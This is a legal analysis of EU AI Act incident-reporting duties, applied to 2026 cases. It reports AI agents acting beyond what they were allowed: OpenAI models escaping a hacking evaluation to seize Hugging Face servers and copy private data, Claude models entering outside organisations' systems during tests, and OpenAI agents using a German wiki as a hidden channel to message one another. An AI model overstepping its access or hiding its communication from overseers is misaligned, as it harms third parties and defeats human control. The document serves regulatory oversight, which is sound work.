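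Read literally, the Code's definition covers every occasion on which a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, even to someone who never uses them. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, the obvious objection is that this could mean more reports than the AI Office could ever read. Another objection is cost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges that reporting systems can be expensive to set up and maintain, but cites evidence that they can prevent costly incidents and recalls. It also points out that the paperwork can depend on the severity of the event, and that companies pay for reporting only when something happens. That last point is less reassuring for near misses, which happen far more often than accidents.

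Legal exposure may be the hardest problem with near-miss reporting. A provider that reports a near miss tells the enforcing authority that a safeguard failed, when nobody was hurt and perhaps nobody outside the company would otherwise have known. A provider that expects legal trouble from such reports has a reason not to look for near misses.

A general duty to report near misses would therefore probably work badly. A narrow duty is more promising, limited to cases where a safeguard failed and one of the gravest results nearly occurred. California has roughly this kind of rule. According to Fischer and Presta, developers there have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so danger alone can trigger the duty. The Code's five-day category is similar. It includes the theft of a model's weights, which has usually hurt nobody by the time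 the report is due but is reported because of what the thief might do next.

The AI Office can request information from providers about other near misses, but it has to know what to ask about. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Who sees the reports

Under Article 78, the European Commission undertakes to keep incident reports and other information it obtains through supervision confidential, particularly to protect intellectual property, trade secrets, and public safety and security. Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed account of how an intruder stole a model, or how a user got past its safeguards, could help another attacker.

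Article 78 does not prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The AI Office could therefore tell other developers about a new kind of failure without naming the company or revealing how to reproduce it, though neither Article 55 nor Commitment 9 requires it to.

On 16 November 2026, the AI Office presented a review of technological developments, including incidents, to the Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of the Code's signatories. This would be a suitable place to share lessons from incidents, although the taskforce's stated purpose is the coherent application of the Code. Companies that have not signed the Code would need another channel.

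The Code depends on this kind of sharing. When signatories identify risks and update their Model Reports, they have to consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, including those of other companies. If one developer finds that its model can disable a monitoring tool, every competitor with a similar model should reconsider its safeguards. But the developer doesn't have to tell them, and if neither it nor the AI Office does, they may have to learn of the problem from the press.

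## Did the AI agent incidents of 2026 have to be reported?

OpenAI probably had to report its models' July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. That conclusion depends more on the Code of Practice and the Commission's reading of the Act than on the Act's wording. Whether Anthropic had to report that its models entered outside organisations during tests depends partly on whether those models were already on the EU market. The duty to report is most doubtful for OpenAI's agents' use of a German wiki in the spring, though OpenAI did file a report about it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests inside a laboratory. Even if it does, a serious incident requires a kind of harm that is hard to find in any of these cases.

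### Who knew what, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

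The intrusion began around 10 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Under the Code, the reporting period starts on the day a provider learns of its model's involvement, so the five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach would have ended on 25 July. One OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the reporting period for the July intrusion could not start before the intrusion happened. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* mentions that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the date doesn't appear to be public, and it is unclear whether OpenAI filed a formal report.

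The wiki case began earlier but became public later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to message one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters found that the company's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI has filed an incident report, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when. If "weeks" means at least two, a five-day limit would have passed before OpenAI's public confirmation. That doesn't prove the report was late, because OpenAI may have told the AI Office before it told the public.

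Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It assessed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Press coverage of the EU's inquiries mentions three organisations. Anthropic must have known of the first cases by 30 July, so a five-day limit for reporting those would have ended by 4 August. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission seems to have publicly confirmed an incident report.

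| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company aware of its models' involvement | 20 July | Weeks before 5 September; exact date not public | By 30 July at the latest for the first cases |
| Public disclosure by the company | 21 July | 5 September | 30 July to 9 September |
| Report to the AI Office | OpenAI notified it; date not public | Filed; the Commission withholds the date | None publicly confirmed |
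| End of a five-day limit | 25 July | Unknown, but probably before 5 September | 4 August at the latest for the first cases |
| End of a 15-day limit | 4 August | Unknown | 14 August at the latest for the first cases |

The last two rows show when each limit would have ended if it applied.

OpenAI did not report every incident. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had sent no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with OpenAI. The headline of Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the EU's rules, but the article says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

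### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The case against a duty to report rests on Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service" (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, concludes that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and Article 55 binds providers of models on the market. Lawyers raised the same objection in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

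This argument is strong for the research model, and it has a second basis that Küsters does not mention. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out pre-market prototypes, so a model that OpenAI never intended to sell probably isn't a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense, let alone one with systemic risk.

But the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the research model. In *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a lobby group for small technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product, available in Europe, and that its provider therefore has to report serious incidents. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) also distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from "an even more capable pre-release model". Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by 10 July, as seems likely, the exemption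 did not cover OpenAI's test of it. The main weakness in Küsters's analysis is that he treats the case as if only an unreleased model had taken part.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This distinction makes sense if the duty to report depends on a released model taking part. If OpenAI had run the test with the research model alone, Hugging Face would have suffered nearly all the same damage, but the legal basis for requiring a report would have been much weaker.

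Arguing that GPT-5.6 Sol played a minor part probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because indirect causation is enough under Article 3(49) and the Code refers to a model's "involvement". GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private data into a public dataset, so it caused part of the harm itself. Reports under the Code should cover the chain of events, so the AI Office would have learned a good deal about the research model even from a report limited to GPT-5.6 Sol.

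Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, the version OpenAI was testing still counts as GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its reduced safeguards. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the long first phase of training on bulk data. Whatever the provider develops from that run is the same model, before and after release. This makes it difficult for OpenAI to argue that the tested version is different because it does not sell it.

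The same rule could extend Article 55 to the research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI trained it in May and June by reinforcement learning, which normally starts from a pre-trained model. If that pre-trained model was also the basis of a product on sale, the Commission could treat the research model as a version of it. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves open whether the two share a pre-training run.

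Under the Code, signatories should take appropriate measures along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. The provider of a model that later reaches the market therefore can't ignore what happened during testing. It is much less clear that the phrase covers a prototype that never reaches the market. Even if it does, neither the Code nor the guidelines can override an exemption that Parliament and the Council wrote into the Act.

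The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. This describes a planned field trial. OpenAI was measuring how well models could hack and meant to do so in isolation, so its test does not fit the definition, even though the models reached Hugging Face's real servers. The result is odd, because a company that carefully tests its product on real users has more duties than one whose models break into another company by accident. That is a good reason to change the law, but a court would have to stretch the present wording to treat an escaped laboratory test as real-world testing.

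A simpler argument is that breaking into another company is not "testing", whatever the provider was doing when it began. Recital 97 gives this some support, since it says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An attack on Hugging Face is hard to describe as purely internal. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and it cannot make an unreleased prototype count as a model on the market.

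On the text, then, Küsters is probably right about the research model, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance about GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Next Web notes that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents in the wiki case ran on a released model. In Anthropic's case, one of the models was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If the model was on the EU market when it entered the outside system, the exemption did not cover that test. Otherwise, Anthropic has the same defence OpenAI has for its research model.

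### Which harm did each case cause?

Even if the Act applies, an incident counts as serious only if it leads to one of the four results in Article 3(49). There is no sign that anyone died or was injured in any of the three cases.

The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classifies the Hugging Face attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure. This is weak evidence for a duty to report, because an AI wrote the entry's explanation and the OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views. The AI Act also requires the disruption to be serious and irreversible, but Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity. A website for sharing models is also hard to compare with critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

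Damage to property is not much easier to show. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, it matters whether the damage is permanent. Copying a file does not damage the original, and a company can clean and reuse a compromised server. Hugging Face presumably spent a lot of money on its response, but that would be a financial loss and not obviously harm to property.

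Point (c), on fundamental rights, is more likely to apply. The EU Charter protects personal data, and the agents found and shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials. If these belonged to individuals, or if the private data included personal information, someone may have infringed data protection law. Such an infringement could meet a literal reading of point (c), though probably not the draft guidance. But a successful attack does not prove that Hugging Face's security was inadequate, and it is unclear how data protection law would apply to what OpenAI's agents did.

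A serious cybersecurity breach, the category that the Commission and the Code add to the four results, fits much better. The Code mentions cyberattacks without specifying who must be the victim. The Commission's guidelines refer to breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, which could mean only attacks *on* a model, not *by* one. The July incident probably meets even that narrower test, because the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had committed to reporting such a breach within five days. In California, however, officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI.

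Anthropic has also signed the Code, and unauthorised access to outside organisations is the same kind of event. If a released model was involved and the breach was serious, the five-day reporting limit should apply. But "serious" is not defined here, and a breach is less clearly serious when an agent logs in and looks around than when it takes over dozens of servers.

The wiki is the hardest case. The Next Web reports that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The site's owner may have 18,000 posts to delete, which is a nuisance but reversible. The draft's 5% floor for property damage is little help with a dormant wiki that may have cost almost nothing. It is also unclear whether the agents breached any security, since many wikis let anyone write on them. On the available facts, this was probably not a serious incident.

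The case still matters because agents that set up a hidden channel for two months could use another one for something worse. If a released model was involved, the Code's duty to update the Model Report would fit the case better than its incident rules. OpenAI may have filed the incident report as a precaution, so the filing is not good evidence that the law required it.

### What the Commission has done so far

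Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

More incidents followed. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by then legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend.

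In October it became public that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarises a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 14 October that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the companies. On 9 October she had said that one of the security topics was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

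Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, lists what the Commission wanted to know from OpenAI and Anthropic:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest.

None of these questions concerns when the companies learned of the incidents or when they reported them, although the full requests may cover this.

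On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no formal opening as of 6 December.

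The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine for late reporting looks unlikely in the Hugging Face case, because the five-day limit ended on 25 July, eight days before the Commission's powers began, and penalties do not normally apply to earlier conduct. OpenAI faces a greater risk of a fine over the wiki if its leadership learned of the case in August and then waited to report it. The Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information, according to The Next Web, so both companies have to be careful with their answers.

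The Commission may not need to show a reporting failure. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) gives this theory some support, since it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. The Commission would not have to establish one of the four harms, because a risk assessment can be inadequate even if nobody gets hurt. But OpenAI and Anthropic could still argue that, under Article 2(8), the Act did not apply to unreleased models. The Commission would have a stronger case if it started with the models they had already put on sale.
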